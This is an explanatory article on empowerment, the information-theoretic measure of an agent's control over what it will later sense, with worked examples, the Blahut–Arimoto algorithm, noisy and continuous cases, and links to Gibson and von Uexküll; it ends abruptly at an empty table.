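# Empowerment as a measure of an agent's autonomy and freedom of choice over its near future

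## What empowerment is

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures how much influence an agent has over what it will sense in the near future. An agent here is anything that takes in signals from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a chimpanzee, a person or a robot. Empowerment is measured in bits. It is zero when nothing the agent could do would affect what it later senses, and it rises with the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reliably bring about.

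Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005 in two papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment*. Later researchers have used it to motivate artificial agents that have no reward. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) note in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that researchers have also used it to explain how people explore.

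### Options and preparedness

Empowerment is based on the intuition that, other things being equal, it is better to have options than to lack them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin their survey chapter, *Empowerment*, with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would probably say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle in sight and without working out how it would affect their lives. People also prefer being rich to being poor, healthy to sick, and free to imprisoned. Salge and colleagues think these preferences are partly about preparedness, since the better state leaves a person able to do more, whatever turns out to need doing. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can realise more outcomes.

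The 2005 papers give a wider range of examples. A high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates. A person with more money can choose from more activities. A bacterium that feeds on sugar lives longer where sugar is concentrated, so it has more chances to move somewhere good for reproduction. The closest model is what players of the board game Othello call mobility, the number of moves open to a player in a given position. Players with more moves do better on average, and Klyubin and colleagues describe the discovery of mobility as a breakthrough in Othello strategy. A player who cannot see how a position will end can still prefer positions that offer more moves.

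### The gap the measure was meant to fill

Engineers commonly give adaptive systems a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each situation so that the system can prefer some to others. They usually write it by hand for one system and one task, and must start again when either changes. Klyubin and colleagues asked whether nature has a more general solution. Homeostasis, which keeps variables such as body temperature or blood sugar within bounds, is a partial one. The mechanism is much the same across organisms, but the variables it regulates, and how it regulates them, had to evolve separately in each group.

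Evolution is also poorly suited to shaping individual choices, because its feedback comes largely through death, a single wrong action can be fatal, and a population can try only a small fraction of the behaviours open to it. Animals therefore need proxies for survival that work within a lifetime. Pain is one such proxy, since an animal that touches fire pulls away because it hurts, without estimating how burns affect its life expectancy. Klyubin and colleagues conjectured that there might be a much more general proxy, a utility function that would apply to any organism.

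Such a function has to meet three requirements, which Salge and colleagues set out as follows:

- It is *local*: the agent can compute it from how things work in its immediate surroundings, without knowledge of the whole world.
- It is *universal*: the same formula applies to every agent and every environment, so that scores stay comparable even if the agent's body changes completely.
- It is *task-independent*: no goal and no external reward enters into it.

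Money, status and sugar all fail the second requirement because none of them applies to every agent; a bacterium, for example, has no money. But each tracks how many things its owner can do, and Klyubin and colleagues proposed to measure that directly. Their slogan for an agent that maximises this measure is "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

Curiosity, the other well-known general motive, leads an agent to value situations in which it still has something to learn. Empowerment can be high even in a situation the agent already understands, such as a familiar room with many exits.

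The empowerment score does not depend on the claims people have made about it. One can compute a prisoner's empowerment without believing that the prisoner, or natural selection, maximises it. Salge and colleagues list three hypotheses: that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, that evolution tends to increase it, and that it gives artificial agents a motive useful for many later tasks. They say that the work so far settles none of them. More recently, *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) argues for the first hypothesis on the grounds that control over future states makes an organism more likely to meet its future bodily needs.

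### The perception-action loop

A measure of an agent's options has to count outcomes rather than actions, and it has to allow for outcomes that the agent can bring about only some of the time. Mobility counts actions, but Klyubin and colleagues argue against this because different actions may lead to the same result, and the same action may lead to different results on different occasions. A hundred actions that all produce the same sensation give an agent no control. If the agent can reliably force the world into either of two states that it can tell apart, it has, in their words, "two futures to choose from".

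The formal definition uses three variables to describe the agent and its surroundings. S is the agent's sensor reading, A is its action, and R is the state of everything else, including whatever in the agent's own build affects the results of its actions. S can combine readings from many sensors, and A can combine the actions of many limbs. Time is divided into steps, and a subscript on each variable gives the step.

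The variables influence each other in a fixed pattern called the perception-action loop. The state of the world $R_t$ determines the reading $S_t$, possibly with some randomness. The agent picks an action $A_t$ based on $S_t$. Then $A_t$ and $R_t$ together produce the next state, $R_{t+1}$, which produces the next reading, $S_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. For a cyclist, $S$ is what the rider sees and feels, $A$ is the turn of the handlebars and the push on the pedals, and $R$ includes the road, the traffic, the bicycle and the rider's weight and strength.

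An action can affect a later sensor reading only through the environment, R. To measure this influence, Klyubin and colleagues treated the environment as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent now is the sender, the agent a little later is the receiver, and the actions are the signal. The more the receiver could learn from the sensor about which action the sender chose, the more that choice affects what the agent senses. Claude Shannon's work of 1948 gave engineers a theory of how much information a channel can carry.

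Before applying that theory, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) cut the arrow in the loop that leads from the sensor reading to the action. In *Keep Your Options Open*, they compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, its body. The score therefore depends on what the body and its surroundings permit, regardless of the agent's habits and plans.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

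The theory starts from *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has observed it. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, since it takes three yes-or-no questions to find out which one occurred. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because the result is usually easy to guess, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. For a given number of possible outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely. The grid example further on relies mainly on this fact.

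*Conditional entropy*, written H(S|A), is the uncertainty that remains about S, on average, for someone who already knows A. Subtracting it from the original uncertainty gives the *mutual information* between the two:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S|A).$$

This is how much, on average, knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the sensor reading.

Suppose an agent can turn a switch on or off and can see a lamp that follows the switch. If the agent picks each position half the time, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so H(S) is 1 bit. The switch's position determines the lamp's state, so H(S|A) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If someone disconnects the switch and the lamp flickers at random, H(S) is still 1 bit, but H(S|A) is also 1 bit, so the mutual information falls to zero. It is also zero if the lamp is stuck on, because then the lamp's state is never uncertain. The agent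 is powerless in both broken cases because its choice has no effect on the lamp.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, so it can't by itself measure what the agent *could* do. If the switch is reconnected and the agent chooses "on" nine times in ten, the mutual information is 0.47 bits, even though the switch and lamp work exactly as they did when it was 1 bit. The *channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any set of probabilities for the actions can produce, so it depends only on how the switch and lamp work. For the working lamp it is 1 bit, however the agent actually behaves.

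A second reason to prefer capacity is that mutual information is symmetric, so it registers correlation regardless of the direction of influence. If someone carries an umbrella whenever the sky is dark, carrying it will correlate with hearing rain an hour later, though umbrellas do not cause rain. Salge and colleagues therefore require the probabilities of each outcome to come from intervention, which means setting the action from outside, regardless of the circumstances, and observing what follows. If the person carried an umbrella on randomly chosen days instead, the correlation would disappear.

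### The definition

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from the agent's action to its later sensor reading:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

Here p(a) stands for the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions, and the maximum is taken over every possible set of these probabilities. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) stress in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the probabilities that achieve the maximum serve to score the situation, not to predict what the agent will do. Even an agent that seeks high empowerment would not normally act on them. It would use them to calculate its empowerment in each place, then move to the place where it is highest.

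A single action is often too short a stretch to reveal much. Most rooms look alike to someone who can take one step. The 2005 papers therefore define *n-step* empowerment, in which the sender's signal is a whole sequence of n actions and the receiver reads the sensor once, after the last of them:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n}).$$

The mathematics stays the same, because each sequence of n actions counts as one big action, where n is called the horizon. An agent with five actions has 25 such sequences when n is 2 and 3,125 when n is 5. In this original form, the agent commits to the whole sequence at the start and does not adjust it to what it senses on the way, which engineers call open-loop. Abel and colleagues start from a later version, by Philippe Capdepuy, in which the agent can respond as it goes.

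The definition so far gives one figure for an agent and its world taken together, averaging over the states in which the agent might find itself. To compare one situation with another, Salge and colleagues fix the state of the world at a particular r:

$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S\,|\,r).$$

The only change is that the probabilities of the sensor readings are now conditional on the world starting in r. With this version we can say that a traveller has less empowerment after losing a passport, or that a chess piece has more in the middle of the board than in a corner. It is also the version that matters for autonomy, because people ask how free someone is in their actual situation.

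### An agent on an open grid

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the definition with an agent on an endless grid of square cells. Its five actions are moving one cell left, right, forward or back, and staying put. Its sensor reports its exact position, and every move succeeds.

Because the world is deterministic, the sequence of actions determines where the agent ends up. H(S|A) is therefore zero, and the mutual information reduces to H(S), the uncertainty about the final position. Entropy is highest when all N possible outcomes are equally likely, in which case it equals $\log_2 N$. So the agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

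Counting them takes a line of arithmetic. With n steps the agent can reach any cell whose sideways and forward distances add up to n or less, and since it may stay put it can also stop early at a nearer one. There is one cell at distance 0, there are 4 at distance 1, 8 at distance 2, and in general 4k at distance k. The total is

$$1 + 4(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 2n^2 + 2n + 1.$$

| Steps | Action sequences | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
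|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | $\log_2 5$ ≈ 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | $\log_2 13$ ≈ 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | $\log_2 61$ ≈ 5.93 bits |

The gap between the second and third columns shows why empowerment isn't a count of actions. Moving left then right, moving right then left, and staying put twice all leave the agent where it started. Sequences with the same effect on the sensor count as one option, so at five steps more than three thousand sequences amount to only 61 options.

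In the two-step case, an agent that picked all 25 sequences equally often would end up at its starting cell one time in five, since five sequences lead back there, and at each far corner of its range only one time in 25. The entropy of its final position would be about 3.54 bits. The maximisation raises this to 3.70 bits by favouring the sequences that lead to the outlying cells, so that the agent reaches each of the 13 cells equally often. Empowerment is this maximum, whether or not the agent would ever choose its actions that way.

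Every cell on this grid has the same surroundings, so the agent's empowerment does not depend on where it starts. At five steps it is 5.93 bits in every cell, and an agent looking for the most empowered place would have no reason to move.

### The "bubble of autonomy"

The cells within reach form a diamond around the agent, which can be pictured as a space where the agent can choose its position. Salge and colleagues use a phrase that fits this picture, the "bubble of autonomy", in passing while discussing whether something like empowerment could have its roots in physics, below the level of living things. One candidate is the mechanism that Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), a force that pushes a physical system towards states from which its possible futures are most varied, as measured by entropy. In simple physical systems, the force produced behaviour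 that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe as tool use and social cooperation. Salge and colleagues regard this as a possible "proto-empowerment", provided that physicists can derive the underlying principle, which attempts up to then had failed to do. They add that it would lack any reference to the "bubble of autonomy" that would accompany a cognitive agent.

They put the phrase in quotation marks and do not define it there. It does not seem to have caught on, so we have to infer its meaning from the contrast they draw. A force that favours varied futures does not distinguish the futures an agent chooses from those that merely happen to it. For example, someone on a raft in rapids without a paddle could be in any of a great many places ten seconds from now, but none of that variety depends on what the person does.

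The two terms of the formula $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S|A)$ correspond to the bubble and the autonomy. The bubble is $H(S)$, the variety of what the agent might sense at the horizon. It is centred on the agent's present state $r$, and the horizon $n$ limits how far it can extend. Subtracting $H(S|A)$ accounts for the autonomy, because it removes the variety that would remain even if the agent's choice of actions were known. The maximum over $p(a)$ also belongs to the autonomy half, since it treats that choice as the agent's own. For the person on the raft, the two terms are equal, so empowerment is zero.

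This reading is a reconstruction, but several later papers describe empowerment in closely matching terms. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) presents it as maximising the variety of an agent's observations while keeping them controllable. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) starts from Wissner-Gross and Freer's force and shows that one form of empowerment is an agent-controllable version of it that excludes uncontrolled variation. According to *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), only information that is "both actionable and perceivable" adds to the score. None of the three uses the word "bubble" to describe the measure, and they mostly add precision to the image by clarifying the subtraction.

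On the open grid the subtraction removes nothing, and the bubble is the whole diamond of 61 cells. Now suppose that the agent's legs stop working and a gusty wind carries it instead, leaving it equally likely to be in any of the same 61 cells after five steps. Its empowerment falls from 5.93 bits to zero because its actions no longer affect where it ends up, although an observer who looked only at where it might end up would see no difference.

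## From bits to a number of options

The open grid's 5.93 bits came from counting 61 cells, and anyone who has only the 5.93 can recover the count, since $2^{5.93} \approx 61$. The same conversion works in any deterministic world with a finite number of sensor readings. As on the grid, $H(S|A)$ is zero, so

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} H(S) = \log_2 N \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{\mathfrak{E}} = N,$$

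where N is the number of different readings the agent can produce. Salge and colleagues show a map of five-step empowerment in a maze of ten cells by ten, with values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. Converted, that is 11 cells within reach from the worst-placed position and 46 from the best.

A number of options is easier to picture than a number of bits, but bits from independent choices can be added, while the numbers of options have to be multiplied. Someone who can choose among 8 meals and, independently, 4 films has 3 + 2 = 5 bits, or 8 × 4 = 32 possible evenings. Each extra bit doubles the number of options, so going from one option to two adds one bit, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. Going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds about 0.0014 bits.

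The logarithm doesn't change the ranking of deterministic situations, so empowerment agrees with the economists' rule of ranking opportunity sets by their number of options. The logarithm does affect averages. Suppose a prisoner spends half the time in a cell with 1 option and half in a yard with 16. The average empowerment is 2 bits, which converts to 4 options, but the average number of options is 8.5. Averaging bits gives the geometric mean of the counts, which is lower than the ordinary mean whenever the counts differ.

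The count also depends on how much of the result the receiver observes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version in which the receiver observes the whole path, so in a deterministic world $2^{\mathfrak{E}}$ counts distinguishable paths. On the open grid, two steps can reach 13 end points by 25 different paths, so counting paths instead of end points raises the score from 3.70 to 4.64 bits.

### An unreliable switch

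When results are uncertain, $2^{\mathfrak{E}}$ is usually not a whole number. If the lamp in the switch example ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, someone who knows the switch's position still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. This is H(0.1), the entropy of an outcome with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. It is the same for both positions, so $H(S|A)$ is 0.47 bits however often the agent uses each. $H(S)$ is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the agent uses both positions equally. Empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and $2^{0.53}$ is about 1.4.

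| How often the lamp is wrong | $H(S\mid A)$ in bits | Empowerment in bits | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.89 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.44 |
| 1 time in 4 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.14 |
| Half the time | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A 10% failure rate removes almost half the bit because nothing marks the failures, which makes every reading a little doubtful, including the correct ones. If the switch sparked visibly whenever it failed and left the lamp's state unreadable, only a tenth of the bit would be lost, leaving 0.9 bits.

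A switch that fails half the time gives the agent no more control over the lamp than a disconnected one. It leaves one effective option, which amounts to no choice. As the failure rate rises past one half, empowerment increases again, reaching a full bit when the switch is wrong every time, because the lamp then reliably does the opposite.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states that an agent can induce. They use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and an empowerment of $\mathfrak{E}$ nats corresponds to $e^{\mathfrak{E}}$ options. In one of their examples, a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 cells has six actions (four moves, pick up, drop off), and each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. There are 216 sequences of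 three actions, but the plotted values run only from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or from about 5 to about 16 effective successor states. Empowerment is generally low in the corners and high in central cells. It is also higher near a waiting passenger, because picking someone up is another way to change the state of the world.

### Actions that count as one

On the grid, sequences with the same effect on the sensor counted as one option. This also holds under noise, because an action affects mutual information only through the probabilities of the sensor readings it produces. If two actions produce the same probabilities, removing one doesn't change empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues would keep both only if one uses more resources than the other.

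Jung and colleagues use an extreme case to show why the maximisation matters. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same state and one leads to a different state. If the agent picks all 100 equally often, it ends up in the common state 99% of the time, and the mutual information is only about 0.056 nats, barely more than one effective option. The mutual information is highest when the agent picks the one different action half the time and spreads the other half over the remaining 99. It is then ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which corresponds to exactly two options. Two is the sensible answer, because a person with 99 ways of staying in a town and one way of leaving it can either stay or leave.

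Duplicates of this kind become more common as the horizon grows. In another example, an agent with two actions moves among three states, one of which is a dead end it can never leave. From one of the other states, the two actions lead to different states. Over five steps there are 32 sequences, and a large share of them finish in the dead end. If all sequences are equally likely, the effective number of options falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, but it stays at 2 throughout with the probabilities that maximize it.

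Two actions whose results partly overlap count as more than one option but fewer than two. In the remaining state of that example, the two actions sometimes lead to the same place, and the one-step value is 1.71 options. Variety within the results of a single action adds no options. Someone who can either roll a die or toss a coin faces eight possible results but has two options. The formula gives 1 bit because the person controls only which game is played, and the result always shows which one they chose.

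### Finding the best probabilities

In a deterministic world, counting readings is enough. With noise, someone has to find the action probabilities that give the maximum, and the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published in 1972. It starts from a guess and improves it in rounds:

1. Give every action a probability $p(a)$. Equal probabilities will do.
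2. Work out how often each reading would occur under those probabilities. Call this $q(s)$.
3. For each action, compute $d(a) = \sum_s p(s|a)\log_2 \frac{p(s|a)}{q(s)}$. This measures how much the action's results stand out from the usual run of results.
4. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the average of $d(a)$, weighted by $p(a)$, has almost ceased to grow. That average is the mutual information under the current probabilities.

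The procedure gives higher probabilities to actions with distinctive results. The starting guess must give every action a probability above zero, because step 4 only multiplies the probabilities and so cannot raise one from zero.

With the 100 actions, one round is enough. The common state has $q = 0.99$ and the rare one $q = 0.01$, so step 4 multiplies the weight of each ordinary action by 1/0.99 and that of the odd one by 100. The 99 ordinary actions together and the odd one alone then each have a weight of 1, and rescaling gives each side one half. In every deterministic world, a single round likewise makes all reachable readings equally likely.

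A noisy channel takes longer. Suppose the lamp has a loose contact. "Off" always leaves it dark, but "on" lights it only half the time. If the agent starts with equal probabilities, the lamp is lit a quarter of the time and dark for the rest. "Off" then has

$$d(\text{off}) = \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.75} \approx 0.415,$$

and "on" has

$$d(\text{on}) = 0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.25} + 0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.75} \approx 0.208.$$

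Step 4 multiplies "off" by 1.333 and "on" by 1.155. After rescaling, the probability of "on" has dropped from 0.5 to 0.464.

| Stage | p(on) | d(on) | d(off) | Mutual information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| After one round | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| After two rounds | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

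The probability of "on" settles at 0.4, where both actions are equally distinctive and step 4 no longer changes it. Empowerment is 0.322 bits, or 1.25 effective options. "On" is chosen less often than "off" because it fails half the time, leaving the lamp dark just as "off" does.

The true capacity always lies between the weighted average and the largest d(a). After two rounds, it must be between 0.320 and 0.359 bits, and further rounds narrow this range.

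### Continuous worlds

Counting options for quantities that vary continuously, such as position, force and temperature, requires an extra assumption. If an agent can set a dial to any number between 0 and 1 and its sensor reads the setting exactly, its empowerment is infinite. With one decimal place, it has ten settings to choose from, or 3.3 bits. With two, it has a hundred, or 6.6 bits. Each further decimal place adds another 3.3 bits, and there is no limit to how many it can use.

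Computer simulations have a milder form of the problem because their numbers have finite precision. Almost every action sequence still produces a slightly different result, so every state gets the same empowerment, the logarithm of the number of sequences, whether a pole is falling or balanced. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to their deterministic simulations. They interpret the noise as limited precision in the agent's actions or sensors, which any physical robot would have.

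The simplest noisy case has an exact solution. Let the reading be the action plus noise, where the noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance N. The actions need a limit too, since otherwise the agent could space them so far apart that the noise never confused them. The usual limit is that the average squared size of the action, called its power, may not exceed P. For a given variance, the Gaussian distribution has the largest entropy, so the best choice is to spread the actions in a Gaussian as well. The reading then has variance P + N, and subtracting the entropy of the noise gives

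$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\big(2\pi e(P+N)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e N) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right).$$

With a signal-to-noise ratio P/N of 15, empowerment is half of $\log_2 16$, or 2 bits, which corresponds to four effective options. The readings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{P+N}$, four times the noise's $\sqrt{N}$, so roughly four settings can be told apart despite the noise. Reaching three bits takes a ratio of 63, and reaching four takes 255. Past the first bit or two, each extra bit requires about four times the power.

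When an agent has several independent ways of acting, Salge and colleagues add up one such term for each and divide the power among them. They chose to limit power because this makes the problem solvable, but they expect other limits to describe a real robot's motors better.

Rounding the readings also makes the value finite, but careless rounding can create spurious options. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. At 1.5, a step left and a step right give different readings. At 1.0, both steps round to 1. If the agent's own sensor is that coarse, the agent does have more perceptible control at 1.5. If the rounding is only a researcher's convenience, the difference is an artefact, because the agent can make the same movements from every point on the line.

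*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) requires anyone comparing the empowerment of different systems to report the resolution or noise model and hold it fixed. A claim that one agent has four options and another has eight is incomplete without this information, since halving the noise's standard deviation would roughly double both figures.

### Controlled and uncontrolled variety

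The formulas make it possible to say more exactly how empowerment differs from the variety that Wissner-Gross and Freer had in mind. *Causal Entropic Forces* measures that variety as the entropy of all the paths that a system might follow from its present state $x_0$ over a time τ, and makes the force F proportional to the slope of this entropy:

$$S_c(x_0,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(\text{path}\,|\,x_0)\,\ln \Pr(\text{path}\,|\,x_0)\, d(\text{path}), \qquad F = T_c\,\nabla S_c.$$

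The constant $k_B$ converts the result to physical units, and $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. The formula has no action variable and no subtracted term, so it resembles $H(S)$ without $H(S|A)$.

The force therefore vanishes when the system and its environment are deterministic, since only one path then leads on from each state. In such worlds, empowerment is simply a count of the agent's options. The agent on the open grid has 61 options at five steps because the calculation treats its moves as open choices, whereas path entropy includes only variation that comes from chance.

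Even so, the two quantities often favour the same behaviour. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, the force drives a particle to the centre of its box, and it makes a cart swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. Klyubin et al. and Jung et al. found that agents maximising empowerment also balance poles. This is probably because the random kicks in *Causal Entropic Forces* act on the same parts of the system that the force moves. The kicks can then represent an agent's random actions, and the variety they create is close to the variety an agent could have chosen.

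The force may be less general than those examples suggest. Kappen (2013) argued in *Comment* that if time moves in steps and the noise is equally strong in every state, the path entropy is the same everywhere and the force is zero. Kappen also argued that in continuous time the entropy depends on a reference that the original paper does not specify. Empowerment can still distinguish states under noise of constant strength, because the agent's actions may reach further from some states than from others.

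*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* treats the subtracted term as a constraint on variety, and compares empowerment with the maximum occupancy principle, which has no such constraint. Under that principle, agents seek the greatest possible variety of future actions and states. In simulations these agents avoid death because the programmer has made it a state in which nothing ever changes. A real body, however, can take on far more arrangements as it decays than it could in life. An agent that wanted variety of any kind should therefore find death attractive, unless it distinguished the variety it causes from the rest. By definition, empowerment counts only the variety an agent causes, so a dead agent scores zero however its remains disperse. The argument is weaker against the published simulations of the maximum occupancy principle, which by default rewarded only variety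 of action, because a dead agent takes no actions.

People seem to respond to both parts of the formula. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) reports that children and adults are sensitive to both controllability and variability when they intervene to learn what causes what.

### Choices made only once

The figure of 1.4 options for the unreliable switch describes a long run of presses, not any single press, because it comes from Shannon's theory of long messages. *One-Shot Classical-Quantum Capacity and Hypothesis Testing* (2010) describes ordinary capacity as the average number of bits per use when the sender uses the channel arbitrarily often and the error shrinks to zero. An agent that presses the switch a hundred times, looking at the lamp after each press, can choose among $2^{100}$ patterns of pressing. For long runs like this, the theory implies that the agent could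 pick out roughly $2^{53}$ patterns different enough that the lamp would nearly always reveal which one it had used. That is 0.53 bits per press.

The agent can work around the errors by repetition if it has more than one press. If it presses the switch three times in the same position and goes by the state the lamp shows most often, the chance of a wrong result falls from 10% to 2.8%.

*The Single-Serving Channel Capacity* examines how many bits a channel can carry in a single use if the sender accepts an error probability of at most ε. With the switch that fails one time in ten, someone who tolerates a 10% risk has two options, or 1 bit, but someone who tolerates any less has only one option, or 0 bits, because neither position guarantees a particular result. The value of 0.53 bits lies between these two and is not correct for either level of risk. In general, the single-use capacity depends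 on how much risk the sender accepts, and it is calculated with smooth min- and max-entropies instead of Shannon's entropies.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that this repeated-use meaning applies to any channel capacity, and that in deterministic worlds, such as their examples, the value reduces to an error-free count. So $2^{\mathfrak{E}}$ is literally a number of options when actions have deterministic results. With noise, it is an average rate over repeated uses. A longer horizon does not provide those repeated uses, because the agent still sends one sequence of actions and reads the sensor once at the end.

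This matters for freedom because people make many of their most important choices only once, and situations with the same score can be quite different for someone choosing once. For example, suppose one vending machine has two buttons and always works, while another has four buttons but half the time keeps the money and delivers nothing. Both have a capacity of exactly 1 bit, or two effective options. A person with a single coin might well prefer the first machine, or the second if only that one sells what they want.

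## Why only sensed effects count

Counting outcomes requires deciding when two outcomes differ, and the physical event alone doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on who is observing. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand does something different from turning it with the right. The result is the same for an observer who checks only which page is open afterwards, but different for the reader, who felt and saw which hand moved.

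An observer may also know of effects that the agent does not. In the paper's second case, a neurosurgeon notices that a person can make a particular neuron in their own brain fire. If the person never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, they will never know that they have this control.

Klyubin and colleagues therefore define what an agent does solely by what that agent perceives. They exclude what other agents perceive and any influence visible only from a "god's eye view" of the world. In practice, this means nobody has to decide from outside which states of the world matter, because the agent's sensor already determines that. The agent can also, in principle, calculate its empowerment from its own actions and sensor readings, as a local measure requires.

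The rule still leaves open what to measure. The n-step version uses only the sensor reading at the end of the n steps. If the reader's hands are back in their lap by then, turning the page with either hand gives the same reading, so the two actions count as one option. Klyubin and colleagues note that the receiver could instead be the whole series of readings, or the agent's memory. Either would make turning the page with the left hand and with the right hand two options again.

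### Gibson, von Uexküll and the animal's own world

The idea comes from the American psychologist James J. Gibson, who argued that animals normally view the world in terms of what they can perceive and do, rather than as a geometrical space full of Newtonian objects. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on vision, Gibson uses "affordance" to mean what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A flat, rigid, knee-high surface affords sitting, but a seat that is knee-high for an adult is too high for a small child. Affordances therefore depend on the body as well as the object, and Gibson describes an animal's ecological niche as a set of affordances.

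Klyubin and colleagues say that they go further than Gibson by making actions as important as perceptions and by putting a number on the result. They also differ from Gibson by counting only the effects an agent can sense, whereas for Gibson an affordance exists whether or not the animal perceives it. Suppose two mushrooms look and taste alike, but one is nourishing and the other poisonous. They have different affordances, but choosing between them adds nothing to empowerment unless the eater feels ill within the horizon.

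On this point empowerment is closer to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, whose "Umwelt" principle Salge and colleagues credit with an early picture of the perception-action loop. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), Uexküll calls everything an animal perceives its perception world and everything it produces its effect world. Together they form a closed unit, the Umwelt, or environment, which is only part of the animal's surroundings. The tick's Umwelt is very small. Of all the things around it, the tick picks out butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off.

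Uexküll also describes an experiment by the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber that shows how sensors determine the number of outcomes. If an experimenter touches the nape of someone's neck with the two points of a compass, a little over a centimetre apart, the person feels two touches. As the experimenter moves the compass down the person's back without changing the gap, the points seem to get closer, until the person feels only one. If the person's skin were the sensor, touching one or the other of two places this far apart would count as two outcomes on the neck but only one further down.

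Empowerment covers only the *sensorimotor niche*, the part of an agent's Umwelt that it can both affect with its actuators and register with its sensors. A person can see the stars but not affect them, so the stars belong only to the perception world. A person also adds carbon dioxide to the air with every breath without noticing it, so the carbon dioxide belongs only to the effect world. Neither adds to the person's empowerment.

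Feiten (2020), in *Mind After Uexküll*, distinguishes two senses of the word Umwelt. It can mean the physical properties that an organism can perceive and act on, or the world as the organism experiences it. Feiten argues that only the second sense is faithful to Uexküll, who wanted biologists to treat animals as subjects. Measuring empowerment requires only the first sense, because an engineer can list how a robot's sensor readings depend on its actions without supposing that the robot experiences anything.

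Feiten also discusses a passage in which Uexküll asks readers to imagine a bubble around each animal in a meadow. The "bubble of autonomy" may echo this image, but it holds only the sensed futures that the agent can bring about, whereas Uexküll's bubble holds everything the animal experiences, including things it cannot affect, such as the weather.

### Gibson's objection to Shannon information

Gibson might not have welcomed this use of ecological psychology, because he thought Shannon's theory had no place in the study of perception. Klyubin and colleagues quote his objection, which includes the line "The world does not speak to the observer." In *"Information" in Visual Theory*, an unpublished manuscript, Gibson (1969) similarly argues that the information in light is outside the observer and available to anyone who attends to it, so there is no sender or receiver.

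Klyubin and colleagues reply that information theory doesn't require anyone to intend a message. They cite Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) as having successfully applied the theory to perception and action without that assumption. Mutual information requires only two variables and the probabilities that link them. A thermometer reading carries information about the temperature of a room, although the room isn't trying to communicate.

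Empowerment has a further defence. Its sender is the agent, so nobody has to imagine the world speaking.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Gibson saw perception as an activity that takes time, in which the eyes move, the light reaching them changes, and they move again. The usual form of empowerment leaves this activity out because the agent fixes its actions in advance and reads its sensor once.

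### The box experiment

Klyubin and colleagues showed what the restriction does by adding a box that fills one cell of the open grid. The agent has the same five actions as before. They tested both a fixed box and one the agent could push. They also varied whether the agent's sensor recorded the box's position as well as the agent's own, and calculated five-step empowerment for each starting cell.

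| What the sensor records | Box fixed | Box pushable |
|---|---|---|
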